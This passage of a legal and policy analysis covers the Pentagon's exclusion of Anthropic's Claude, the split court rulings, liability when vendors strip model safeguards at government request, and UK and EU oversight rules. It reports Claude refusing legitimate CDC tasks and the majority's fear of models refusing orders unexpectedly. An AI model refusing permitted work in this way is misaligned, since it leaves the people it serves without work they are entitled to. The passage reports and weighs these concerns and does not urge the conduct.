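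Even so, Hegseth made both designations on the same day and after the same quarrel. It is hard to believe that a wish to punish Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive for one and played no part in the other. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the department could tolerate Anthropic's views in general, but it doesn't explain why Michael listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons for the risk.

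The department may keep Claude off its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in work for the department. It may not use section 3252 against Anthropic on these facts or enforce Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all commercial dealings with the company. Civilian agencies may buy Claude. A company that makes aircraft parts can therefore use Claude to design a civilian airliner but not a fighter.

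That line is hard to maintain inside a business. Contractors often use other companies' software that has Claude built into it, and their engineers may use the same tools for every customer. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors relying on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. Some will presumably drop Claude altogether because that is simpler, which would give the lawful exclusion some of the effect of the unlawful boycott. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. The surviving exclusion could account for a good part of that loss.

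### Whether Anthropic's limits made Claude unreliable

On practical grounds, the majority argued that a commander cannot depend on a model that might refuse an order. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. However, the government no longer disputes that Anthropic cannot interfere with a model after delivering it.

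After that concession, the remaining concern is not that someone at Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, but that Claude might refuse a task because of its training. The department tests models with prompts that imitate their intended uses, and a model that objects to a certain kind of request will usually object during the tests as well. An unexpected refusal would therefore have to come from a situation that the testers had not tried, which could happen with any vendor's model. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI.

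The majority also relied on experience, with Katsas writing that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". Lin described only one such case, the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those refusals show that training can get in the way of legitimate public work, but they came from the commercial version of Claude, so they are weak evidence about Claude Gov.

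The courts differ most on what happened during the overseas operation. According to RedState, Anthropic put press reports into the D.C. record that identified the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude in the operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin found only that the executive had asked a software vendor a question, and that Amodei had given an assurance before the exclusion that Anthropic did not object. If Lin's version is right, the department had been told that Anthropic did not object before it excluded the company, and the only remaining uncertainty was about future operations.

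The majority has a stronger argument about future models. Katsas thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform work that the department considered authorised and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the court relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could supply new versions. Lin observed that the department can refuse a version it distrusts. However, it would then fall behind opponents with newer models.

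Courts ask whether a secretary's prediction about national security is reasonable and has some support, not whether it is correct. By that standard, the majority could fairly find that Claude posed some risk. It is much harder to see why the department's only option was to exclude Claude immediately from all its systems. The department could have kept Claude out of weapons and live operations while leaving it in office software, where a refusal would only delay someone by a few minutes. It could also have demanded a list of every restriction trained into Claude Gov and a promise to disclose new ones. Either measure would have addressed the fear that Claude would refuse unexpectedly.

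### What a vendor that keeps a limit can expect

Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a vendor gains little protection from being open about its limits. Anthropic told the department exactly what it would not permit, and the majority accepted that the company's motives were good, but neither fact kept section 4713 from applying. A vendor that kept its restrictions secret would be worse off, because it might also count as a saboteur under section 3252.

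Putting a limit in the contract instead of the model might help a vendor somewhat. The majority based its reading of "manipulate" on training, so a vendor could argue that a contractual limit does not manipulate the system. But Anthropic's two limits for Claude Gov were already contractual, and the majority still upheld the exclusion because Anthropic might build them into the model later. That reasoning would apply to almost any vendor that trains its own models and refuses "all lawful uses".

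The majority's definition would also apply, in part, to vendors that have signed with the department. Under it, OpenAI manipulates its product just as Anthropic does, through the filters it says it controls. The department has chosen not to treat that as a risk it needs to remove, and perhaps it has good reason to trust a company that accepted its terms. But the definition then does little to separate safe vendors from dangerous ones. The decision depends almost entirely on whom the secretary trusts, so a vendor may not be able to tell from the statute whether it is at risk.

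The free speech rulings leave more room for a challenge. Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects a vendor's public advocacy, but neither held that it entitles a vendor to keep a contract after refusing a term. A vendor in a similar dispute would therefore want a clear record that it negotiated politely, offered to help with a handover, and had said the same things in public for years without trouble. Anthropic had such a record, which helped persuade Lin that the department was reacting to the publicity, although Katsas cited the same years without trouble as evidence of the opposite.

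The two cases also show that the courts can be slow to help. Anthropic got the California injunction in about two and a half weeks, which is fast. Its section 4713 challenge took more than six months to decide, the exclusion stayed in force throughout, and Anthropic lost. Even if it had won, contractors would already have reorganised their work around other models. A large company with other customers can survive that, but a start-up that sells mainly to the military might not, and it would probably accept the department's terms long before a judge heard the case.

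### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts grant very few of these requests, but this one has a better chance than most because the ruling was divided and addressed a new question that affects a whole industry. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argued that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

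If the court agrees to a rehearing, it will normally cancel the September judgment. The exclusion would remain in force unless the judges also suspended it, which the panel refused to do in April.

In California, the government appealed on 2 April against the preliminary injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment has since replaced the injunction, so the government would need to appeal against the judgment itself, normally within 60 days. It is unclear whether it has done so. If the Ninth Circuit hears the case and agrees with Lin about the motive, two federal appeals courts will have given opposite accounts of why Hegseth acted, and the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to take the case.

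## Remedies for people harmed

Anthropic knew from Hegseth's announcement what to complain about, and it could afford lawyers. An injured person may have neither advantage. They can in principle sue the government whose staff used the model, or the vendor that supplied it, but the law treats a soldier, a foreign civilian and an American at home very differently. In each of the three invented cases below, someone had removed a vendor's limit before the harm happened.

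### The Federal Tort Claims Act

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 is the main law that lets people sue the United States over injuries. It makes the government liable for its employees' negligence roughly as a private employer would be under local law. The injured person must first claim compensation from the agency, normally within two years, and can go to court if the agency refuses or takes longer than six months. A judge hears the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The Act doesn't cover mistakes by contractors, so a claim against the government must rest on what officials or troops did.

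Congress kept the government's immunity for several kinds of claim, including claims over "discretionary" decisions. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a judge first asks whether the official had a choice, because an official who ignores a binding rule is not exercising discretion. If there was a choice, the government is immune if that kind of choice involves public policy, such as weighing safety against speed, even if the official chose badly.

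A decision to remove a vendor's limit will usually fall within that immunity. No statute requires the department to keep a vendor's limits, and Hegseth directed officials in his January 2026 strategy to remove usage restrictions. An injured person would have a stronger claim if somebody skipped a mandatory step. In *Berkovitz*, a child caught polio from a vaccine, and the Court let the case proceed because his family alleged that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the test data its rules required.

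Directive 3000.09 requires testing when a weapon's software changes. A claimant would have a much better argument if they could prove that an official had a filter switched off and never ordered the test, rather than only that switching it off was unwise. The department holds the evidence they would need, which is the order that changed the filter and the programme's test file.

### A service member injured in training

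Suppose the Army is testing a robotic supply vehicle driven by a commercial AI model. The vendor built in a block that stops the vehicle whenever it detects a person within 20 metres. Units complain that the vehicle stops constantly, so the programme office asks the vendor in writing to remove the block. The vendor replies in writing that the model often fails to recognise people lying down, then removes the block. During an exercise, the vehicle runs over a soldier in a prone firing position and crushes her legs.

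She cannot sue the government. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court held that service members cannot sue under the Tort Claims Act for injuries "incident to service", and a training exercise clearly qualifies. The Court noted that injured troops already receive benefits without having to prove fault, and in later cases it said such suits would damage discipline. The Act does not contain this rule, and Justice Clarence Thomas has repeatedly urged his colleagues to reconsider it. Congress made one notable exception in 2019, for administrative claims over medical malpractice.

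*Feres* would still apply whatever she proved about the override, even if an officer had removed the block recklessly and against the vendor's written advice. A constitutional claim for damages would also fail. In 1987 the Court rejected such a claim from a former sergeant to whom the Army had secretly given LSD.

The soldier could still sue the vendor for negligence or for selling a defective product, under the law of the state where the accident happened. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product for this purpose, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to go ahead. If the soldier won, the vendor would generally have to pay the damages itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1977 that a supplier cannot recover that money from the government under the Tort Claims Act. A careful vendor might therefore ask for an indemnity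 before removing a safeguard. Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the department promise one for unusually hazardous risks.

### The government contractor defence

The vendor's best defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which also arose from a training accident. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outward, as the federal contract required. The Supreme Court reasoned that since nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, letting people sue the supplier over the same choice would undermine the government's immunity.

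A supplier has the government contractor defence if the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the United States about dangers it knew of but the government did not. How easily a vendor can meet these conditions depends on how the safety restriction was removed.

| Condition | The vendor removes a technical safeguard at the department's written request | The vendor drops a contractual ban | The department alters the model itself |
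|---|---|---|---|
| Approved specifications | Probably met, if the request names the safeguard | Doubtful, because permission to use a model is not a design | The vendor can say the altered feature is not its design |
| Conformity | Met, if the vendor removed only what the request covered | Hard to judge without a written performance standard | The vendor need only show that the original model conformed |
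| Warning | Met, if the warning described the danger that caused the injury | Met on the same terms | An earlier warning still helps, but the vendor may not know that a new one is due |

In the soldier's case, the vendor meets all three conditions for the missing block. The office named the block to be removed, the vendor removed only that, and its letter described the danger that injured her. But her lawyer could argue that the real defect was the model's failure to recognise people lying down. The department never specified this weakness. It was already in the vendor's ordinary product, where the block had kept it from hurting anyone.

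This is a good argument, because the defence generally does not protect a "stock model", one that the government buys as it comes. The vendor would reply that the department had read the letter and so accepted the weakness knowingly. Some lower courts have treated a decision to keep using equipment with a known flaw as approval of its design, so she might lose on that point.

The written warning therefore mainly protects the vendor, and leaves the soldier with no compensation beyond her military benefits. The Supreme Court included the third condition because a supplier would otherwise have an incentive to keep quiet about risks, since telling the government might lose it the contract. But if the defence fails on either of the other conditions, the written warning is strong evidence that the vendor knew its product was dangerous.

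An "any lawful use" clause gives a vendor much less protection than a specific request, because no official has necessarily considered any particular safeguard. A vendor that gives way on general terms may thus be more exposed to injury claims than one that insists on a signed instruction for each change. (A vendor under a formal Defense Production Act order could also claim that Act's protection from liability.)

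### What *Hencely* changed

In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided 6–3 on 22 April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made it harder for contractors to escape lawsuits over harm in war zones. Fluor, a logistics company, had employed an Afghan man at Bagram Airfield under an Army programme that favoured local hiring. He was a Taliban operative, and in 2016 he built a bomb on the base with tools he had checked out from work and killed five people with it. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who confronted him, suffered a fractured skull and permanent brain injuries. The Army concluded that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required.

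The lower courts had dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was working under military command in a war. Thomas, writing for the majority, rejected that rule. A contractor has a defence when the government told it to do what it is being sued for, but Fluor had allegedly gone against its instructions. Thomas used an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. A state can still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both requirements.

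Many AI contracts are closer to the air conditioner than to the helicopter hatch, because the department typically asks for a capability and leaves the vendor to decide how to train the model. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* said that contractors will now need to show a close link between their conduct and a specific federal policy. A request to remove a named filter would provide that link, but a general request for fewer refusals might not, particularly if the vendor chose the retraining method and that method made the model worse at something else.

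Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that the Constitution keeps state law out of combat operations altogether. He expected Fluor to blame the military for clearing the bomber, which could require the military to hand over sensitive documents and commanders to answer questions under oath. An AI vendor would probably use the same defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) noted that Congress could still legislate to protect contractors, as it has done for atomic weapons testing.

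*Boyle* concerned equipment, and a vendor that runs its model in its own cloud is arguably selling a service. Such a vendor would rely instead on *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction* (1940), which protects a contractor that does what the government validly authorised. In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* that *Yearsley* provides a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A contractor whose *Yearsley* defence is rejected before trial must therefore wait until the case ends to appeal. This could help an injured person, since an early appeal can delay a case by a year or more.

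The vendor also has to prove its own defence, which gives it a strong reason to produce the department's request and its own warning letter. A suit against a vendor may therefore be the most likely way for an override to become public. The soldier would have more trouble getting the Army's records, because the government would not be a party to the suit. Under its own rules, the government can refuse to let officials testify or hand over documents, and she would have to challenge that refusal separately. The military normally keeps its safety investigation of an accident confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, but it often conducts a second, legal investigation whose report families can obtain.

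If the vehicle were classified, the case might never reach a jury. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's automated anti-missile gun, the Phalanx, had not fired, and relatives sued its makers. Two federal appeals courts upheld the dismissal of their suits because litigating how the weapon worked would have revealed state secrets.

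### A civilian killed in a strike abroad

Suppose analysts at a combatant command use a commercial model to prepare target lists. One of the vendor's safeguards stops the model from recommending a building if the newest imagery of it is more than 30 days old. Before a large air campaign, the department has the vendor disable this check. The model then recommends a warehouse that a militia abandoned months earlier. An officer approves the strike, and it kills a man who had moved there with his family.

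His widow would face three exceptions in the Tort Claims Act if she sued the government. The Act excludes any claim "arising in a foreign country", and in 2004 the Supreme Court held that this depends on where the injury occurred. She therefore could not avoid this exception by proving that officials approved the override in Virginia or that the analysts worked in Florida. The Act also excludes claims arising from combatant activities in time of war, and the discretionary function exception would cover the choice of target.

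She would also fare badly under other laws. Courts have treated the choice of military targets as a political question, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2017 when it dismissed a suit over two Yemenis killed by a drone. Foreigners abroad generally have no rights under the US Constitution. She could not sue the officer who approved the strike either, because a 1988 statute makes the United States the defendant in place of federal employees sued for acts within their jobs. Officers could once be held personally liable. In *Hencely*, Thomas recalled an 1804 case in which the Court made a Navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders.

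Until June 2026, the widow might have sued the vendor under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreigners had used to bring human rights cases. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that option in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), holding that judges may not create new claims under the statute for violations of international norms. The plaintiffs had alleged that Cisco developed surveillance technology that China used to find and arrest them for their religious beliefs. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026) explains that the Court also ruled out aiding-and-abetting claims under the Torture Victim Protection Act.

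The *Cisco* decision soon undid the best-known verdict against a military contractor. In 2024 a jury awarded $42 million to three men over torture at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where CACI supplied interrogators to the US Army. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) reports that the Fourth Circuit affirmed the award in March, then reversed itself on 28 August because of *Cisco*. The men had argued that CACI's conduct resembled piracy, one of the few old offences that still support a suit under the Alien Tort Statute.

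After *Hencely*, the widow's one possible remedy is to sue the vendor under ordinary negligence law. The closest earlier case arose in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defence system, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims against both in 1992. *Hencely* undermines that ruling's protection of the manufacturers, because state law is now displaced only where the conduct at issue was in effect the military's own.

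But the vendor disabled the imagery check on the department's instructions, and the department chose the target, so both look like the military's own decisions. The widow's claim would have a real chance only if the vendor had departed from its instructions, for example by also removing the label that showed analysts the date of each image. A court might then have to apply the negligence law of the country where her husband died. Alito raised that prospect in *Hencely* as a reason for keeping such cases out of court.

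A person harmed by a strike on a building would have to prove that the model recommended the building, that the disabled safety check would have stopped the recommendation, and that the officer would not have chosen the building anyway. The prompts, the model's answers and the strike file are on the department's classified systems. The vendor has the request to disable the check but may have no other records.

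The US strike that hit a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war suggests how hard it would be to establish causation, although no public evidence connects the strike to the removal of a vendor's limit. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying a Bloomberg report, Pentagon investigators found that dated imagery and heavy dependence on AI contributed. Some staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had worked from outdated information.

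Those accounts are compatible, which makes a claim difficult: some people failed to update the data, others relied on software to detect the error, and each company can blame somebody else. Defense One (2026) reported that Claude is one component of Maven, so the technical records may also be divided between Palantir, Anthropic and the department. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, but its report is not binding. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike* noted that the Pentagon had published no findings of its own.

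### Payments outside court

The Foreign Claims Act lets the US military pay people abroad for deaths, injuries and damage that its forces cause, normally up to $100,000 a claim. If the robotic vehicle in the training case had run over a villager near an overseas base, his family could claim under the Act and would have to show only that US forces had caused the harm. The Act excludes harm from combat, so the widow of the man in the warehouse could not claim.

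The only remedy available to her is a condolence payment, which the department calls *ex gratia*. Its advantage is that she would not need to prove anything about an AI model. But the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) states that these payments are not required by law, do not admit wrongdoing and are not meant to compensate for the loss. A commander decides whether one is appropriate. The Department of Defense's *Interim Regulations for Condolence or Sympathy Payments to Friendly Civilians* also limit them to "friendly" civilians, so the decision can depend on a family's perceived loyalties as well as its loss.

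US commanders once made condolence payments fairly often. The Intercept (2015) found that the military paid nearly $6 million over almost ten years of war in Afghanistan. Congress has since authorised $3 million a year, but Just Security's *For Another Year, DoD Fails to Make Condolence Payments* counted no payments in 2020, one in 2021 and none in 2022.

The department assessed that US operations in 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three strikes on Yemen in April. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the figures for 2024 were two killed and two injured. The department judged a condolence payment "not appropriate" for each of the three strikes and gave no reason. It did not interview witnesses or visit the sites, because the area was contested. For the third strike, the text of the department's report gives 47 dead and 68 injured, but the table gives 68 dead and 47 injured. The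 official total is correct only if the table is.

Governments can also settle such claims between themselves. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian airliner's victims, eight years after the *Vincennes* shot it down and four years after the court dismissed the families' suit. The settlement required a case at the International Court of Justice, which families cannot bring.

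The department usually makes a condolence payment only after accepting that it caused the harm. Under a 2023 instruction, each combatant command has a cell that collects reports and decides whether US forces "more likely than not" hurt civilians. A family or aid group needs to supply a date, time, specific location and some indication of harm and of a US role. Assessors must not have been directly involved in the event. They are supposed to document the causes, even if the operation was highly classified.

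Such an assessment could record which model helped choose a target and which safeguards were active. The department's account of the process mentions planning data, video and intelligence, but not the version or settings of an AI model. Recording them would be a small change and would preserve evidence that the next software update could erase.

The department now has few people to do the work. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, found that staff across the civilian harm programme had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen by the start of the Iran war. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had said it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists but was left with one. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026)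 reported that the centre had nine staff, down from about 40. The centre also confirmed that the department had stopped work on a common database of civilian harm.

The loss of the database affects the available evidence. The Intercept (2026) reported that the commander in charge of the Iran war said in May 2026 that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. On the same day, the department's inspector general pointed out that the military had stopped funding a system that could have helped. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the inspector general had concluded that the cuts might violate federal law because Congress had required parts of the programme.

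The Pentagon may restore part of its civilian protection program. In April the under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, proposed a staff of 70, which he considered enough to handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments. Senior commanders, who had opposed the original cuts, supported the proposal. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not signed it. With more staff, someone would be more likely to examine a family's report, but the commander could still refuse payment.

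### A US resident wrongly flagged

For the defence intelligence unit discussed earlier, the vendor relaxed a filter so that analysts could build profiles of suspected weapons smugglers. Suppose the vendor had warned that its model often merges people with similar names. The unit runs the model on location and payment data bought from a broker, and the model confuses a suspect with the owner of a small freight company in Ohio. The unit passes the owner's name to other agencies. Border officers start opening his shipments, customers leave, and his bank closes his account without explanation.

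His first difficulty is standing, the rule that a person must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists lacked standing because they feared that the government was intercepting their calls but could not show that it was. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is closer to his case. A credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and the Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses seek damages over the false alerts.

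A false flag that stayed inside the intelligence unit would therefore probably not count as an injury. The freight owner's loss of customers and an account certainly counts, but he has to connect those losses to a flag he has never seen. The unit has the flag and the agencies that received it have copies, but requests under the Freedom of Information Act are unlikely to produce either.

If a plaintiff got far enough to demand the records, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. The privilege took its modern form in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), a suit by the widows of three civilians who died when a military aircraft crashed. Without reading the accident report, the Supreme Court accepted the Air Force's refusal to release it. The report became public decades later and contained very little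 about secret equipment, though it detailed poor maintenance. Judges today may review such documents in private, but they still defer heavily to the government. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Court held that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act's special procedure for surveillance evidence does not displace the privilege.

The surveillance statutes offer money, on narrow terms, to people the government has spied on illegally. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows suits over unlawful electronic surveillance, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that victims can use it to sue individual officials, not the government. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 2712, does allow claims against the United States, with a minimum award of $10,000 for certain wilful violations of the laws on wiretaps, stored messages and intelligence surveillance. Neither statute is much use to the freight owner, because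 the unit bought the data rather than intercepting it. His is the kind of case that worried Anthropic, in which the vendor's limit may have been the only rule against what the unit did.

The Privacy Act of 1974 suits him better. It covers citizens and permanent residents, and it allows damages when an agency intentionally or wilfully keeps inaccurate records and makes an adverse decision because of them. He would have to prove financial loss, such as his lost customers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that distress is not enough. If he could show that officials had read the vendor's warning about similar names and relaxed the filter anyway, he would have evidence that the error was more than carelessness. The warning that protects a vendor under *Boyle* can therefore help establish the department's liability. The vendor and the department both have copies, but the vendor has no duty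 to tell him that the warning exists, and the department can keep classified records from the people they describe.

A claim under the Tort Claims Act would run into other exceptions. The Act excludes claims for defamation, and a false report that he is a smuggler would naturally be described as defamation. It allows claims for false arrest by federal law enforcement officers, but intelligence analysts do not normally qualify as such officers. His claim would be stronger if the flag had led to a raid. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived a suit by a family whose house the FBI had raided by mistake, but left the lower court to decide whether the discretionary function exception still barred the case.

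A person harmed also cannot expect damages for a breach of constitutional rights. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man sue federal agents personally over an illegal search, and it allowed two more kinds of claim by 1980. It has refused every extension since, most recently in June 2025, when it rejected the claim of a prisoner who alleged that guards had beaten him. National security is among the reasons the Court gives most readily for leaving it to Congress to decide whether to allow such claims.

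A man profiled because his name resembles a suspect's could sue the vendor under state law for negligence. The vendor would cite *Yearsley* and argue that it relaxed the filter at the government's request. That defence works only if the government had valid authority for the request, so he would need to prove that the profiling was illegal. With purchased data, it may well have been legal. He would also have to persuade a court that a software company owes a duty of care to a stranger like him. Few courts have considered such a duty, and *Cisco* suggests that the Supreme Court would be reluctant to create new liability for companies that sell surveillance tools to governments.

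A court order to correct the record may help the freight owner more than money would, and it is somewhat easier to obtain because the Administrative Procedure Act waives sovereign immunity for claims that seek no damages. He would still need standing, and the government could still invoke the state secrets privilege. Agencies have often avoided a ruling by removing the plaintiff from a list and arguing that there was nothing left to decide. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let the government end a No Fly List case that way, because it had not shown that it wouldn't put the man back on the list. The freight owner could make the same argument. Removing his name from one list would not restore the vendor's filter, so the model could confuse him with the suspect again the next time an analyst ran the search.

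## Rules in the United Kingdom, the European Union and treaty law

None of the main rules on military AI in Britain, the European Union or treaty law requires a defence ministry to tell a supplier or the public that it has removed one of the supplier's safety restrictions. But British officials must reassess an AI system when it changes significantly, even if the system is not a weapon. British and Dutch courts have also heard the kind of claims over military operations that American judges usually dismiss.

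### Britain's internal checks

The main British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as JSP 936. It covers language models for personnel work as well as software in weapons, but not common office tools where the risk is low.

Staff must assess a project's ethical risks at the start, and again whenever "material changes to scope or outputs" suggest the risks have changed. Relaxing a filter changes what a model will produce, so an override could easily trigger a new assessment. Staff must also test both the old and new behaviour of an updated model.

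Who must approve the system depends on its risk rating. A service or agency can approve a minor risk, while a critical one goes to the second permanent secretary (one of the ministry's most senior civil servants) or, in exceptional cases, to a minister. The rating measures the risk that remains when the controls are working. If a supplier's filter was one of those controls, removing it should raise the rating and might send the decision to someone more senior. But the project team would have to realise that the filter mattered, and JSP 936 does not mention suppliers' usage policies.

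The ministry also describes the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess the extra risk, which gives a team in a hurry some room to avoid a full reassessment.

Each defence organisation must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement on AI ethics, backed by auditable evidence. The public gets only a summary. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) drew on these statements and described the work as "at a formative stage". It assessed how well organisations were managing AI in general, so a supplier could not use it to learn what had happened to its own model.

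### Parliament, auditors and information requests

Under JSP 936, senior leaders' risk reviews are supposed to assure ministers, "and thereby" Parliament, that military AI is safe and lawful. Parliament therefore relies largely on what ministers choose to tell it, and no statute entitles a committee to notice of an override. Committees can still ask questions, and the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee questioned the defence procurement minister and a senior general in public in September 2023, according to the transcript in its *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023).

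Individual members can ask written questions, but the answers are often narrow. In November 2026 the Labour MP Clive Lewis asked the Foreign Office about moves in France, Switzerland and the German army to stop using or exclude Palantir on national security grounds. In the reply, published in UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026), a minister said the Foreign Office had no contracts with the company and so had made no assessment. He added that the department decides on exclusions case by case under the Procurement Act 2023.

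That Act also lets a minister put a supplier on a debarment list as a threat to national security. The supplier can appeal to the High Court, but only on the ground that the minister made a material mistake of law. A judge hearing an appeal from a vendor in Anthropic's position would therefore have little room to question the minister's view of the danger.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, has a legal right to see the ministry's documents. It could check whether officials followed JSP 936 after they switched off a filter. It may not question the merits of a policy, so it could not object to the ministry's aim of removing the filter. Its reports also usually deal with cost and performance rather than one system's settings.

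The Procurement Act should at least make contracts easier for the public to read. Departments must publish most large contracts within 90 days or say publicly why they are withholding them. Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the ministry did neither for a £240 million contract it gave Palantir without competition in December 2025. Publication was more than six months late when an official blamed an "admin error". The delay may have been an honest mistake, since Transparency International found that three in ten contracts under the Act were still unpublished.

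Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The defence exemption applies only if release would be likely to harm the country's defence or its armed forces, and officials must then weigh that harm against the public interest. The exemptions for national security and commercial interests require the same weighing. A requester can therefore argue, before the Information Commissioner and then a tribunal, that the public should know about a removed safeguard even if release would do some harm. US law does not allow this argument for properly classified records. But the British Act exempts information from or about special forces and the main intelligence agencies without weighing the public interest, and some of the most sensitive overrides would probably happen in those bodies.

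As in the United States, a request for information fails if nobody kept it. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported on a request which revealed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI output. The ministry might find it just as hard to say how many models are running with a supplier's filter switched off, although drafting a policy paper is very different from choosing a target.

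### Suing the British government

British soldiers can sue the Ministry of Defence for negligence, whereas US troops generally cannot sue their government for it. The main obstacle to these claims is combat immunity, a rule that the ministry owes no duty of care for what its forces do while fighting an enemy.

In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to extend combat immunity to every decision that contributes to a death in battle. Some of the claims concerned a soldier killed when one British tank fired on another in Iraq. His family said the ministry should have provided better equipment for recognising friendly vehicles. The judges voted four to three to let the negligence claims go to trial, because the ministry can make choices about equipment and training far from the fighting. They also warned courts not to second-guess high policy or decisions made under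 fire.

A soldier run over by a robotic vehicle on a British training ground would therefore have an ordinary negligence claim. If officials had removed the vehicle's safety block months before a deployment and the vehicle then hurt someone in battle, the claim would be less certain but could survive. A commander who had the block switched off during an attack would almost certainly be covered by combat immunity.

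A foreign civilian hurt in a British strike is much less likely to succeed in court. In 2017 the Supreme Court confirmed that foreigners cannot bring tort claims over certain acts of state abroad, such as detention under a policy the government had approved. A planned air strike would probably count as such an act. A 2021 law also bars most injury claims from overseas operations after six years. But secrecy is less likely to end a British case, because a judge can hear sensitive evidence in a closed session while a security-cleared lawyer represents the claimant's interests.

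Britain has a specialist court for surveillance, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. Someone who suspects that an intelligence agency has wrongly profiled them can complain without first proving it, and the tribunal can examine the secret files. A complainant who loses may learn only that the tribunal did not rule in their favour.

### The European Union's exclusion for military AI

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. Armstrong pointed out in *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?* that the Act does nothing towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, although the European Parliament has called for one.

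An army's military use of a civilian model falls outside the EU AI Act, whether or not the army modifies the model. The developer must still document the civilian version and, if the model is among the most powerful, assess serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission. A regulator may therefore know what the original safeguards were, but cannot inspect the army's copy to check whether they are still there. If a police force later adopts the army's version, the Act applies to the police use.

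EU law leaves most of the rest to national law. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state and let governments withhold information that they consider essential to it. A supplier's contract claim or an auditor's access could therefore be quite different in France and Poland.

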